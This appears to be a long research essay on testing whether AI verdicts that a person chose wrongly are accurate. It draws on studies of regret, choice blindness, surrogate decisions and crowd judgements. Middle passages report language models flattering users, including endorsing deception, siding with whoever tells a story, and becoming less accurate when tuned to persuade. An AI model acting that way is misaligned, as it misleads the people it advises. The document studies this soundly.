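Some people don't just lack regret but are glad of what they did. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) whether this can justify a choice. People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. This is often sensible, such as when someone is deciding whether to get up and go for a run. Harman argues that it fails in other cases, even when the person is right that she will be glad and her gladness will be reasonable.

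One such case is a teenager who decides to have a baby now instead of waiting until she could give a child a much better start. Once her son is born, she loves him. If she had waited, he would not exist, so she is glad she didn't. Her gladness is neither irrational nor uninformed, but it doesn't show that she was right to have a child so young. She prefers the life she has because she loves her son, and she didn't have that reason when she decided.

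Harman also considers parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant and decide not to. They may later be glad of their decision, because they love the person their child has become and would not wish for somebody different. But parents who chose the implant would probably be glad too, for the same reason. People disagree about which choice is better for the child, and if parents would be glad either way, their gladness can't settle the question.

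R. Jay Wallace goes further in *The View from Here* (2013), arguing that when we are deeply attached to a person or a project, we are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for that person or project to exist. The young mother therefore cannot wish, all things considered, that she had waited, though she can still judge that her decision was wrong when she made it. On this view, a person will never regret some mistakes, however honestly and carefully she reflects.

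One objection to Wallace's argument is that people do seem to wish they had acted better while being thankful for what followed. But even if such mixed feelings are possible, wishing one had chosen otherwise is different from judging that one chose badly, and a person can do one without the other.

Few people love anything that exists only because they skipped a pension, so later gladness is probably better evidence about pension choices than about the choice to become a parent. But suppose the worker used the extra pay to move to another city, where she met her husband. At sixty she might sincerely say that she would not change a thing, even if she had declined the pension match only because she misread the form. Similarly, patients who come to approve of a treatment they once refused may do so partly because of the lives they have built since.

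### Better ways of asking

The simplest way to keep luck out of someone's answer is to ask before the result is known. In the invented example, an investigator could ask all 200 people whether they stood by their choice after they had made it but before the draw. They could then judge it only by the odds. With a pension, the investigator could ask within a few weeks of the decision, long before anyone knows how the fund will perform.

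An early answer can also mislead, because the worker may be wrong about what it is like to be old and poor. It therefore helps to ask her again after a year, after ten years and in retirement, and to ask for her reasons each time. If she says after a month that she had overlooked the employer's contribution, and gives the same reason ten years later, her regret is good evidence of a mistake. If she first regrets declining after reading that the fund has doubled in value, her regret may be evidence only of bad luck. The investigator should contact everyone each time, including people who seem content, and report how many didn't answer.

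The question should be about the decision, so "Given what you knew and wanted in March, did declining serve you well?" is better than "Do you wish you had joined?" The young mother could call her decision a mistake and still not wish she had chosen differently. But careful wording is not enough, because outcomes still affected the ratings when Baron and Hershey asked explicitly about the quality of the thinking. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions reduced the bias. The worker could therefore write down what she wants, expects and fears when she makes the choice, and reread it before she judges herself. That should work better than asking her to forget what has happened since, which Fischhoff's students could hardly do.

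An investigator who has only later regret to work with can still compare people whose choices turned out equally well. In the invented example, every loser regrets the choice and no winner does, whichever gamble they took. Among people with the same result, regret is therefore no more common after a mistake than after a sound choice, so it gives no support to a model that can tell the two gambles apart. If real losers regretted the 20% gamble more often than the 80% gamble, the difference could not be due to the result and would be some evidence that they were judging the decision.

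## Can people say whether they chose wrongly, and does the model sway the answer?

Even a careful question about regret relies on the worker's self-report, and psychologists have doubted for almost fifty years that people can explain their own choices. Those doubts are mostly about people's reasons for choosing as they did. When people are asked whether they chose wrongly, the greater danger is probably that another person or the model being tested will influence their answer.

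### Mistaken accounts of what moved us

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

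People also blamed influences that apparently had no effect. In another experiment, some students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it believed that it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. So their answers are accurate when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and inaccurate when it is neither. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

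### Defending a choice one did not make

A Swedish group had people explain choices they had never made. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments in which people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. In the group's first experiment, from 2005, participants reported at most 26% of these swaps, even counting those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. In a second experiment, with 80 people, they reported 27.5%.

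In the other cases, people usually explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. "I like big eyes," one said. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. They compared 163 explanations of swapped photographs with 228 explanations of real choices, using word counts and computer analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. An investigator therefore can't easily tell from an explanation whether it describes a real preference.

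Other studies have replicated choice blindness, with varying detection rates. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore pointed out 16.9% of swaps at once, compared with 13% in the original experiment. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found that people missed more swaps when the faces were sad. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants made the kind of decision an eyewitness makes. They pointed out 18.9% of the swaps immediately and had detected 60.9% by the end.

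That gap suggests people may notice more than they report. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, and swapped the result eight times for each person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps when they happened. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants picked out 84% of the swaps and wrongly picked about 3% of the other trials. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them explained that they had thought the false pictures were part of it. One of the ten was openly surprised by the first two swaps, but still gave reasons for choosing those pictures.

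Picking out a swap later doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time, because the question may have prompted them to search their memory. Participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they reported nothing, which supports Grassi and colleagues' view, although pupils can presumably react without the person being aware of the swap. Their second experiment, which used black-and-white faces, supports that view less well, because 23 people reported 60% of swaps at the time but identified only 43% afterwards. Some of the original blindness to faces may therefore be real.

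Which explanation is right hardly matters for a test of error verdicts. Someone who knowingly defends a choice she didn't make, because she thinks the experimenter wants her to, is as unreliable a witness as someone who never noticed the swap. The remedy is easy. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some ratings that were three points off. Once people learned that some ratings were false, they gave the false one as their own in only 3% of cases. An investigator should therefore warn the worker that the record may contain errors, and have her confirm that she did decline, before asking her to judge the decision.

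### People know more about their reasons than experts expected

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion has been very influential, but recent experiments suggest it is too pessimistic. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size and the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

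The correlation between the two averaged 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, such as counting the attributes on which one home was better, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

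To find out whether people were just observing their own behaviour, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger to infer the weights. The strangers' correlations were lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. A language model with only a record of choices is in the stranger's position. It may infer the weights better than the strangers did, but the people who chose probably still know something the record leaves out.

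The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because people can apparently report well on considerations they knowingly weighed and badly on influences they never considered. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes in a table, told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and then asked about those attributes. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that nobody would think to mention, such as the position of the stockings. The worker probably knows whether her rent mattered more to her than her retirement, but she may not know that the layout of the form affected her.

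Some of Morris and colleagues' participants were almost perfectly accurate, while others did worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics in the study predicted who would be accurate, including participants' ratings of their own self-insight, so researchers can't identify accurate people by asking how well they know themselves. A confident explanation isn't much reassurance either. *People confabulate with high confidence* found that people confidently invent explanations when they had only weak internal grounds for a decision.

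### "Was it a mistake?" and "Why did you do it?"

A person can be wrong about why she made a choice but right about whether it served her. Suppose the worker ticked the box for declining partly because it was on the right of the form, but tells an investigator that she declined because of her rent. If she was two months behind, declining may well have been the better choice for her, even though her explanation is incomplete. Another worker may correctly report that she declined because she distrusted the fund, but wrongly conclude that she chose well, since nobody has told her the fund was sound.

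To judge the choice, the worker needs to know what she wanted in March, what the form offered and what declining did for her. She can know all this without having observed her own mind at work, and she can check some of it against a bank statement. Her answer about whether she made a mistake should therefore be the more reliable of the two, at least when she knows the relevant facts. Neither Nisbett and Wilson nor Morris and colleagues asked people whether they had chosen wrongly, so their experiments do not test this directly.

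Her reasons are still evidence of what she wanted and understood, but the investigator can ask about those separately, with questions such as "How much did you think your employer would add?" If she answers "nothing", she misread the form, whether or not that was why she refused. It also makes sense to score a model's label and its explanation separately. If the model labels the refusal a mistake and blames off-putting paperwork, the worker may be able to confirm that it was a mistake but not reliably say whether the paperwork put her off.

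### Written instructions against observed choices

People also have trouble describing their preferences in general terms. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people in the United States chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 similar choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices from the earlier ones, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Just two earlier choices, if they were not too easy, predicted the later ones as well as the instructions did.

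The gap is only three percentage points, but it seems to come from how people write. Instructions that Claude wrote from a person's earlier choices predicted 73% of the later ones. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239, so people had probably left out things they could have put into words. When people had to pick either their own instructions or their past choices as the better guide, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

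These results are a reason not to rely on one short statement of the worker's goals. But they don't show that her choices are a better guide to what she wants, because Ellis and Huang judge each guide by how well it predicts what people do next. Suppose someone intends to take the higher average payoff but keeps miscalculating it. A model that copies her miscalculations will score better than one that follows her instructions, even though the instructions describe what she wants. Error verdicts are most useful when a person's statements and choices diverge, for example because immediate rewards tempt her, but Ellis and Huang acknowledge that her true preferences may be unclear in those cases.

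Models also differ in how they resolve conflicts between a worker's instructions and her earlier choices. When a model had both and they pointed to different gambles, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two models could therefore reach different verdicts on the same worker because one gives more weight to her instructions.

### Stated priorities and what people reward

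Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for a similar gap in people's opinions of AI systems. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and safety in an AI system's answers. The same people then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. The survey had not asked about length, but length had the strongest association with the scores of any feature that Chen and colleagues measured. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, other things being equal.

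Whether people seem to know what they value depends on how researchers measure each quality. Chen and colleagues first used simple features of the text, such as the density of names and numbers to measure factual content. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not give detectably more weight to the matching feature. But they did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Similarly, people's reasons for preferring an answer closely matched their ratings of it on each quality, and had little to do with its measurable features. People gave these reasons and ratings together at the end of a conversation, which may have made the two agree more than they otherwise would.

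Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, but their ranking of the listed qualities did not predict how much length mattered to them. This favours asking the worker whether she would give up £125 a month now to have £250 a month added to her pension. That question is much closer to the decision she faced than asking whether financial security is important, which nearly everyone would agree it is.

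### Working out an answer in conversation

Some people may need help to work out what they think. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system on GPT-3.5 to provide it. In their first study, 21 people watched a computer-controlled character pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner, and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. The system guessed which features of the behaviour each person was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether those mattered too. It then used the conversation to predict the person's judgements of new scenes.

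These predictions were 68% accurate on a measure on which guessing scores 50%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, with nine people and a series of dilemmas for a self-driving car, the figures were 65% and 53%. Both studies were small. A simple neural network reached 79% on the car dilemmas after learning from 30 of each person's judgements.

Participants talked to the system before giving the judgements that served as the standard, and its suggestions led five of the 21 to reconsider what they meant by respect. The system may have predicted their judgements better partly because it had changed them. This needn't be a fault, since reflection is supposed to change some judgements, but it is a reason not to let the model under test guide the worker's reflection.

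### How a verdict can change the answer

A worker who reads a fluent explanation of her mistake may agree with it only because she has read it. The largest experiments on how much chatbots can change people's minds concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Further training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and different instructions increased it by as much as 27%. The more persuasive models persuaded people by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

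The worker knows more about her own rent than most people know about tax policy, so she may be harder to persuade. But she may know very little about pensions, and a model can support its verdict that she made a mistake with plenty of figures. If those figures are accurate and relevant, her change of mind may be an improvement. However, her agreement would look much the same to the investigator if the figures were wrong or irrelevant.

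A flattering model can have the opposite effect and persuade someone that she was right when she would otherwise have admitted a mistake. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom imagined themselves in a dispute while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering advice became more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who received less flattering advice.

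In the real conflicts, nobody could establish who was at fault, so some of the people who became more convinced may have been correct. The disputes were also about how people had treated others, not whether a choice had served the person who made it. But a similar effect on pension decisions seems likely. A worker who starts to suspect that she misread the form may drop the suspicion if a chatbot assures her that her decision was sensible for her circumstances.

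Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, so asking people which verdicts they find helpful would tend to favour a flattering model. Measuring how often people agree with a model is little better, because agreement can rise whether the model persuades people to make mistakes or to correct them.

### Asking before showing the verdict

An investigator can avoid much of this influence by recording the worker's answer before she sees the verdict. The interviewer should ask about several of her decisions, including some the model did not flag, because asking only about the pension would hint that something was wrong with it. The interviewer should not know the verdicts either, because tone of voice could reveal them. The worker judges each decision and says how sure she is, and the investigator scores that answer, whatever she says later.

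If she never noticed the employer's contribution, however, she may defend her choice out of ignorance. The investigator can therefore give her the relevant facts first, without the verdict, and record her answer. If she changes her answer after then seeing the verdict, the model's argument may have shown her something she had missed, or she may have deferred to the model. Asking what changed her mind helps a little, but Johansson and colleagues' participants also gave reasons for choices they had not made.

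### Sham verdicts

Sometimes people have to see the model's verdicts, for instance when an investigator is testing an assistant that will display them. The investigator can then use sham verdicts to measure how far people simply agree with what they are told. This means telling some people that the model considers their choice a mistake when the model did not flag it.

Suppose that people disown 70% of the choices the model really flagged and 45% of the unflagged choices that the investigator falsely presented as flagged. The model would seem to be right 70% of the time, but only the difference of 25 percentage points reflects its ability to tell choices that people will disown from those they won't. With 100 people in each group, each judging one choice, that difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

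The 45% isn't a pure measure of compliance, because the model will have missed some real mistakes, and people might have disowned those without any prompting. To estimate how many, the investigator can add two groups who judge their choices without seeing a verdict. Their answers might look like this:

| Share of choices that people disown | No verdict shown | Told that it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
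| Choices the model flagged | 40% | 70% |
| Choices the model did not flag | 20% | 45% |

People who saw no verdict disowned flagged choices 20 points more often than unflagged ones, so the model can to some extent identify the choices people disown without influencing them. Telling people they made a mistake raised the rate by 30 points for flagged choices and 25 for unflagged ones. The real verdicts may have come with slightly better arguments, but in groups this size the five-point difference could easily be chance.

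The comparison is fair only if the real and sham verdicts look alike and concern similar choices. As with placebo revisions, the sham verdicts on pensions should go to workers who also declined the match, and should be as long and as confident as the real ones. If the real verdicts contain exact figures and the sham ones are vague, part of the 25 points will reflect the quality of the writing. But a persuasive case against a sound choice may mislead people even if every statement in it is true. Testing the label alone, without explanations from either kind of verdict, would avoid this, although it would no longer test the assistant as people would use it.

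The same method can measure the effect of flattery. The investigator tells some people that their choice was sound when the model had flagged it as a mistake. If they say they chose wrongly in 25% of those cases, compared with 40% when people see no verdict, the false reassurance has prevented 15 admissions of error per 100 flagged choices.

These procedures deceive people about their own lives, so the investigator must tell them afterwards which verdicts were false, before anyone acts on one by, say, changing a pension contribution. Sagana and colleagues' participants easily set aside the false ratings once they knew about them, but those ratings concerned strangers' faces. A worker who has been told that she mismanaged her retirement may go on doubting herself, so she should also get the model's real verdict, the facts about her pension and a chance to ask questions. Telling participants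 at the start that some verdicts may be false is fairer to them, but it may not protect them much. In the experiment on identification decisions, warnings helped people detect swaps sooner but not more often.

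## Does agreement among observers settle the matter?

The worker may defend her refusal out of pride, or disown it because a model's verdict swayed her. Strangers who read about her refusal have no pride at stake, and the verdict can't sway them if they never see it. Only one person ticked the box, but an investigator could cheaply hire a thousand strangers to judge her choice, and their careless errors might cancel out.

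### When averaging works

If each observer has a 70% chance of judging a refusal correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of eleven 92%, and a majority of 101 almost always. When one observer overlooks the employer's contribution and another gets the arithmetic wrong, the rest can outvote them.

Now suppose all the observers read the same short description, which says that a 34-year-old on £30,000 declined her employer's match of up to 5% of her salary but doesn't mention her rent. If 70% of such refusals are mistakes, an observer who calls every one a mistake is right 70% of the time. But the other observers have the same reason to give that answer, so they will all be wrong about the same workers, and a thousand observers will be no more accurate than one.

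A majority verdict can be less accurate than a single observer's. If the description makes a sound choice look foolish, each observer might have only a 40% chance of judging it correctly. Even if they judge independently, the majority in a group of 11 will be right about 25% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 2% of the time.

Agreement is better evidence when the observers had different information and different reasons for their answers. Recruiting more people who have read the same description adds very little.

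### Observers who impose their own tastes

Observers who don't know what someone wants may assume it's what they would want themselves. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) studied this by having 303 people in Cologne decide which options a stranger could choose from. In one round, the options were €15 in six months, €3 today plus €10 in six months, or €5 today plus €1 in six months. Participants could remove one or two of them and could also send advice. Their own pay didn't depend on what they removed, so removing an option suggests that they didn't trust the stranger to choose well even with advice.

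They removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. In 65% of the rounds in which they removed something, they said the shorter list was better for the stranger.

Participants might have been protecting strangers from the temptation of immediate cash. If so, they should have removed fewer options when the experimenters delayed all the payments by a week, but they removed about as many. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, which may be a preference rather than a mistake. In another version, the experimenters assigned each stranger a private exchange rate between two kinds of payment to serve as the stranger's preferences, which left little to disapprove of. Participants then removed options and called this helpful in only 12% of rounds, compared with 26% in the main version.

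Participants' own patience also predicted what they did to others. A few days earlier, they had chosen for themselves between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Leaving out the 38% who never removed anything, the most patient participants let strangers take about €1 less today than the least patient did. The gap grew to about €1.60 when participants had to pick a single option for the stranger, which is closer to giving a verdict. The patient participants were stricter, whereas we would expect the impatient ones to be stricter if people were protecting others from weaknesses they knew in themselves.

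People can reasonably use themselves as a guide when they know nothing about a stranger, but here it led them to beliefs that contradicted one another's. The least patient participants expected strangers with unrestricted options to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient participants expected. Among those who removed options, 30% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many strangers they were overruling, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

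Averaging many observers' judgments would cancel out the differences between patient and impatient observers. But the result would reflect the average observer's taste, and adding more observers would only measure that taste more precisely. A worker who cares unusually little about old age would still appear to have made a mistake.

Telling observers what the chooser thinks helps a little. Some strangers said they were impatient and happy about it, while others said they were impatient and often regretted their decisions. Observers let the happy ones take 31 cents more today. This difference was in the right direction, but small compared with the average limit of about €3.25.

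### How well do relatives know what a patient wants?

Observers can be wrong even about someone they know. When a patient can't communicate, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to decide as the patient would have. Researchers test surrogates by asking patients what treatment they would want in a given situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asking the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

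Discussing treatment beforehand did not improve surrogates' accuracy in those studies. But the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which found a median agreement of 71%, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

These percentages can make surrogates seem to know more about the individual than they do, because most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, and surrogates identified only one of the five who didn't. They were right 87% of the time about a procedure to remove the clot, but identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted it. A statistic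 called kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios.

The same problem could affect error verdicts. If most workers who decline a match regret it, a model can agree with most of them by calling every refusal a mistake, but still be wrong about every worker who had a good reason to decline.

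Shalowitz and colleagues also tried predicting patients' wishes without knowing anything about them as individuals. Their rule was that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In scenarios where they could compare this rule with surrogates' predictions, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than most, but even there, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a general rule.

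Surrogates often don't realize how little they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, surveyed 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over who lived with a partner or spouse who also took part. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well. On 11 questions about how much various things mattered to their partner, they gave the partner's exact answer to an average of 5.1. The average rose to 8.6 when they only had to say whether something was important. More confident people were more accurate, but confidence was much too high overall.

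Surrogates make these errors partly because they often project their own preferences onto the patient, as Meier and colleagues note. Another reason is that some surrogates are not trying to predict the patient's wishes. Five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* said they would not use software that predicts patients' preferences, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. An observer asked whether the worker made a mistake could similarly answer a different question, such as whether joining would have been good for her.

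Software has done slightly better than relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss people. The best predicted with 70.6% accuracy whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and all three models were more accurate than the person's partner. However, 63% of Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been only somewhat less accurate.

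A newer proposal is to train a language model on a patient's own messages and other digital records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this faces a dilemma. If the records contain evidence of what the patient wanted, people can read it themselves, with more context than the model would preserve. If they don't, the model will produce something plausible based on what similar people want. The dilemma seems too strict, since a model might combine many weak clues that no relative would have time to find. But it is a fair warning about verdicts on the worker. If she had messaged a friend about her rent arrears, that message would be better evidence than a model's inference about her.

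These studies test predictions of what people want, not judgements about whether they made mistakes, and the patients were answering hypothetical questions. But nobody can tell whether a choice gave someone what they wanted without knowing what that was. If spouses often get this wrong, strangers who have read a short description of a pension decision are unlikely to do much better.

### Online crowds as a standard

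On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers vote on the answers. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used these verdicts to measure how far language models flatter their users, treating the top comment as "a proxy for ground truth". On average, the eight models tested cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had found the poster at fault.

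That is good evidence that the models were more lenient than the forum, but the forum could be too harsh. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the version published a year later, calls crowd judgements a "pragmatic baseline" and acknowledges that they reflect the views of Reddit users and, more broadly, Western and American norms.

The later version also includes a test that relies less on the crowd. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. They asked 11 models to judge both versions. A model that clears both narrators is probably favoring whoever tells the story, whatever its moral standards. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

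Rewriting a story can change the facts, though. If a rewrite leaves out the detail that made someone look bad, a model may be right to clear both narrators. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang audited the benchmark and found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones reduced the measured rate of flattery by 13 percentage points. The remaining rate is still substantial, and researchers continue to use the benchmark, including in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026).

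The forum has more serious limitations as a standard for error verdicts. Readers hear only one side. They can see one another's comments, so their judgements are not independent. Most importantly, they judge whether someone behaved badly towards others, which has little to do with whether the choice served the person who made it.

One poster in the benchmark had been hiding their job from their girlfriend of two years by pretending to be unemployed. GPT-4o's response excused this as a wish to find out what the relationship was like without money. Even if the pretence was unfair to her, the poster may have learned exactly what they wanted to know. In that case, it was wrong but not a mistake in the sense used here. By contrast, the worker who misreads her pension form has made a mistake but wronged nobody.

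This would be an objection to using the same data to test verdicts about mistakes, but not to the benchmark itself, because Cheng and colleagues set out to measure flattery. The posters came to the forum unsure whether they had been wrong, so their later judgments might help settle the matter, but the benchmark doesn't record what they concluded after reading the replies.

### When the model learned from observers

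Language models have learned about people largely from writing, and in much of it people describe and judge one another. A model and human observers can therefore agree because they share a convention. If advice columns repeat that nobody should turn down free money, observers who grew up reading them and a model trained on them will both call the worker's refusal a mistake. The model's agreement then adds little to what the observers already believed.

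Liu and colleagues found that models infer people's preferences from their choices much as observers do. They suggest that published writing could also mislead models trained on it about how people behave, because editors remove errors of reasoning from books, articles and blog posts before publication.

A model's disagreement with observers doesn't show that its verdict reflects the chooser's own standards either. Cheng and colleagues found that in datasets used to train models on human preferences, the preferred answers were more validating than the rejected ones. A model may therefore clear someone whom observers condemn only because training rewarded agreeable answers.

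An investigator needs cases in which observers agree with each other but some choosers disagree with them to tell whether a model has learned more than the convention. Suppose nearly all observers call 100 workers' refusals mistakes. After learning the facts and thinking them over, 60 of the workers agree and 40 stand by their choice. If the model flags 54 of the 60 refusals and 36 of the 40 as mistakes, it agrees with the observers 90% of the time. But because it flags both groups at the same rate, its verdicts don't help identify the workers who would accept them.

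### What consensus can still do

Observers are most reliable when their tastes hardly matter. If someone pays the same bill twice, or enters a pension contribution of 50% instead of 5% and can't pay the rent, almost nobody would defend the choice, including the person who made it. A model that misses such slips has a serious fault, and observers can easily reveal it.

An investigator should still ask some of the people who made the choice, because a choice can look indefensible to observers who don't know the reason for it. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, many of the people who chose a lottery with plainly worse odds, which seems a clear mistake, stood by their choice, perhaps because they wanted to avoid regret.

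For choices that depend on taste, the investigator can measure how much observers are projecting by asking what they would have done. If 80% of those who would have joined the pension scheme call the worker's refusal a mistake, but only 30% of those who would have declined do, the majority verdict depends heavily on whom the investigator recruited. It would help to include people who have been behind on their own rent, and to ask whether declining served what the worker wanted instead of whether it was sensible.

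Observers can also help decide which cases need closer inquiry. The investigator can ask each observer what further fact would change their answer. If many want to know whether the worker was in debt, that is worth asking her.

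## What happened when outside verdicts were put to the people concerned?

Researchers in three areas have come close to running the missing test of error verdicts. In each, an outsider judged that people had chosen badly, and somebody then asked those people what they thought. The outsiders were political scientists with a formula for judging votes, advisers with software for comparing insurance plans, and doctors who overruled patients' refusals of psychiatric care.

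### Voters who studied the candidates again

In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) called a vote correct if the voter would have cast the same vote with full information about the candidates. A voter can therefore know little about politics and still vote correctly. For example, she may not realize that her candidate plans to close her local hospital, but her vote is correct if she would have backed him anyway.

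Lau and Redlawsk ran mock presidential elections to find out how often people manage this. According to Rutgers University's profile *Richard Lau*, 750 people took part over 15 years. After voting in a primary, participants received briefing books on their own choice and a close rival picked by a computer. The experimenters encouraged them to change their minds and asked whether they would still vote the same way. About 70% kept their vote, compared with about two-thirds in the original study.

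This takes too long for ordinary surveys, so Lau and Redlawsk also devised a formula. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) explains that the formula needs the voter's views, which of them matter most to her, and experts' judgement of where the candidates stand. The views can concern parties, policies, the candidates' personalities or the sitting president's record. If she judged one candidate on taxes, the formula compares all of them on taxes, even if she never looked up the others' positions. Her correct vote is for the candidate who best fits her views.

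In the experiments, the formula agreed with voters' own judgements of their votes just over 74% of the time. This is only modestly better than calling every vote correct, which would have matched their judgements about 67% of the time because about two-thirds of the voters stood by their votes.

The formula may also have been less reliable when it judged a vote incorrect than it was overall. Suppose that 67 of 100 voters stand by their votes and 33 don't, and that the formula disagrees with 26 of the 100. If half of those disagreements are votes that the formula calls incorrect but the voters stand by, and half are the reverse, then the formula flags 33 votes as incorrect. The voters disown only 20 of those and stand by the other 13, about four in ten.

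Lau and Redlawsk applied the formula to surveys from the five presidential elections between 1972 and 1988, and estimated that about 75% of voters had voted correctly. Those voters did not receive briefing books, so the 25% judged to have voted incorrectly had no chance to defend their choices. In the invented example, the formula flags as incorrect 13 of the 67 votes that people stand by, or 19%. At that error rate, it would flag many votes even if every vote were correct.

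Some evidence suggests that the formula measures something real. Lau and colleagues found that people were more likely to vote correctly by this measure if they cared who won or knew more about politics, and if the candidates campaigned heavily in their state. They were less likely to vote correctly when a third serious candidate was running. The last result is partly arithmetic, because someone who votes at random is right half the time with two candidates and a third of the time with three. The result for political knowledge is also ambiguous, since well-informed people may be better at giving survey answers that match their vote.

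Both measures have other weaknesses. People may adopt a candidate's positions after deciding to support him, and the formula would then count their loyalty as evidence that they chose well. It could also misclassify a voter who prefers a minor candidate but tactically backs someone who can win. The briefing books avoid these problems but cover only one rival in a large field, so a voter can pass the test while overlooking a third candidate she would have liked better. If she rates the two candidates nearly equally, switching between them is weak evidence that she made a mistake.

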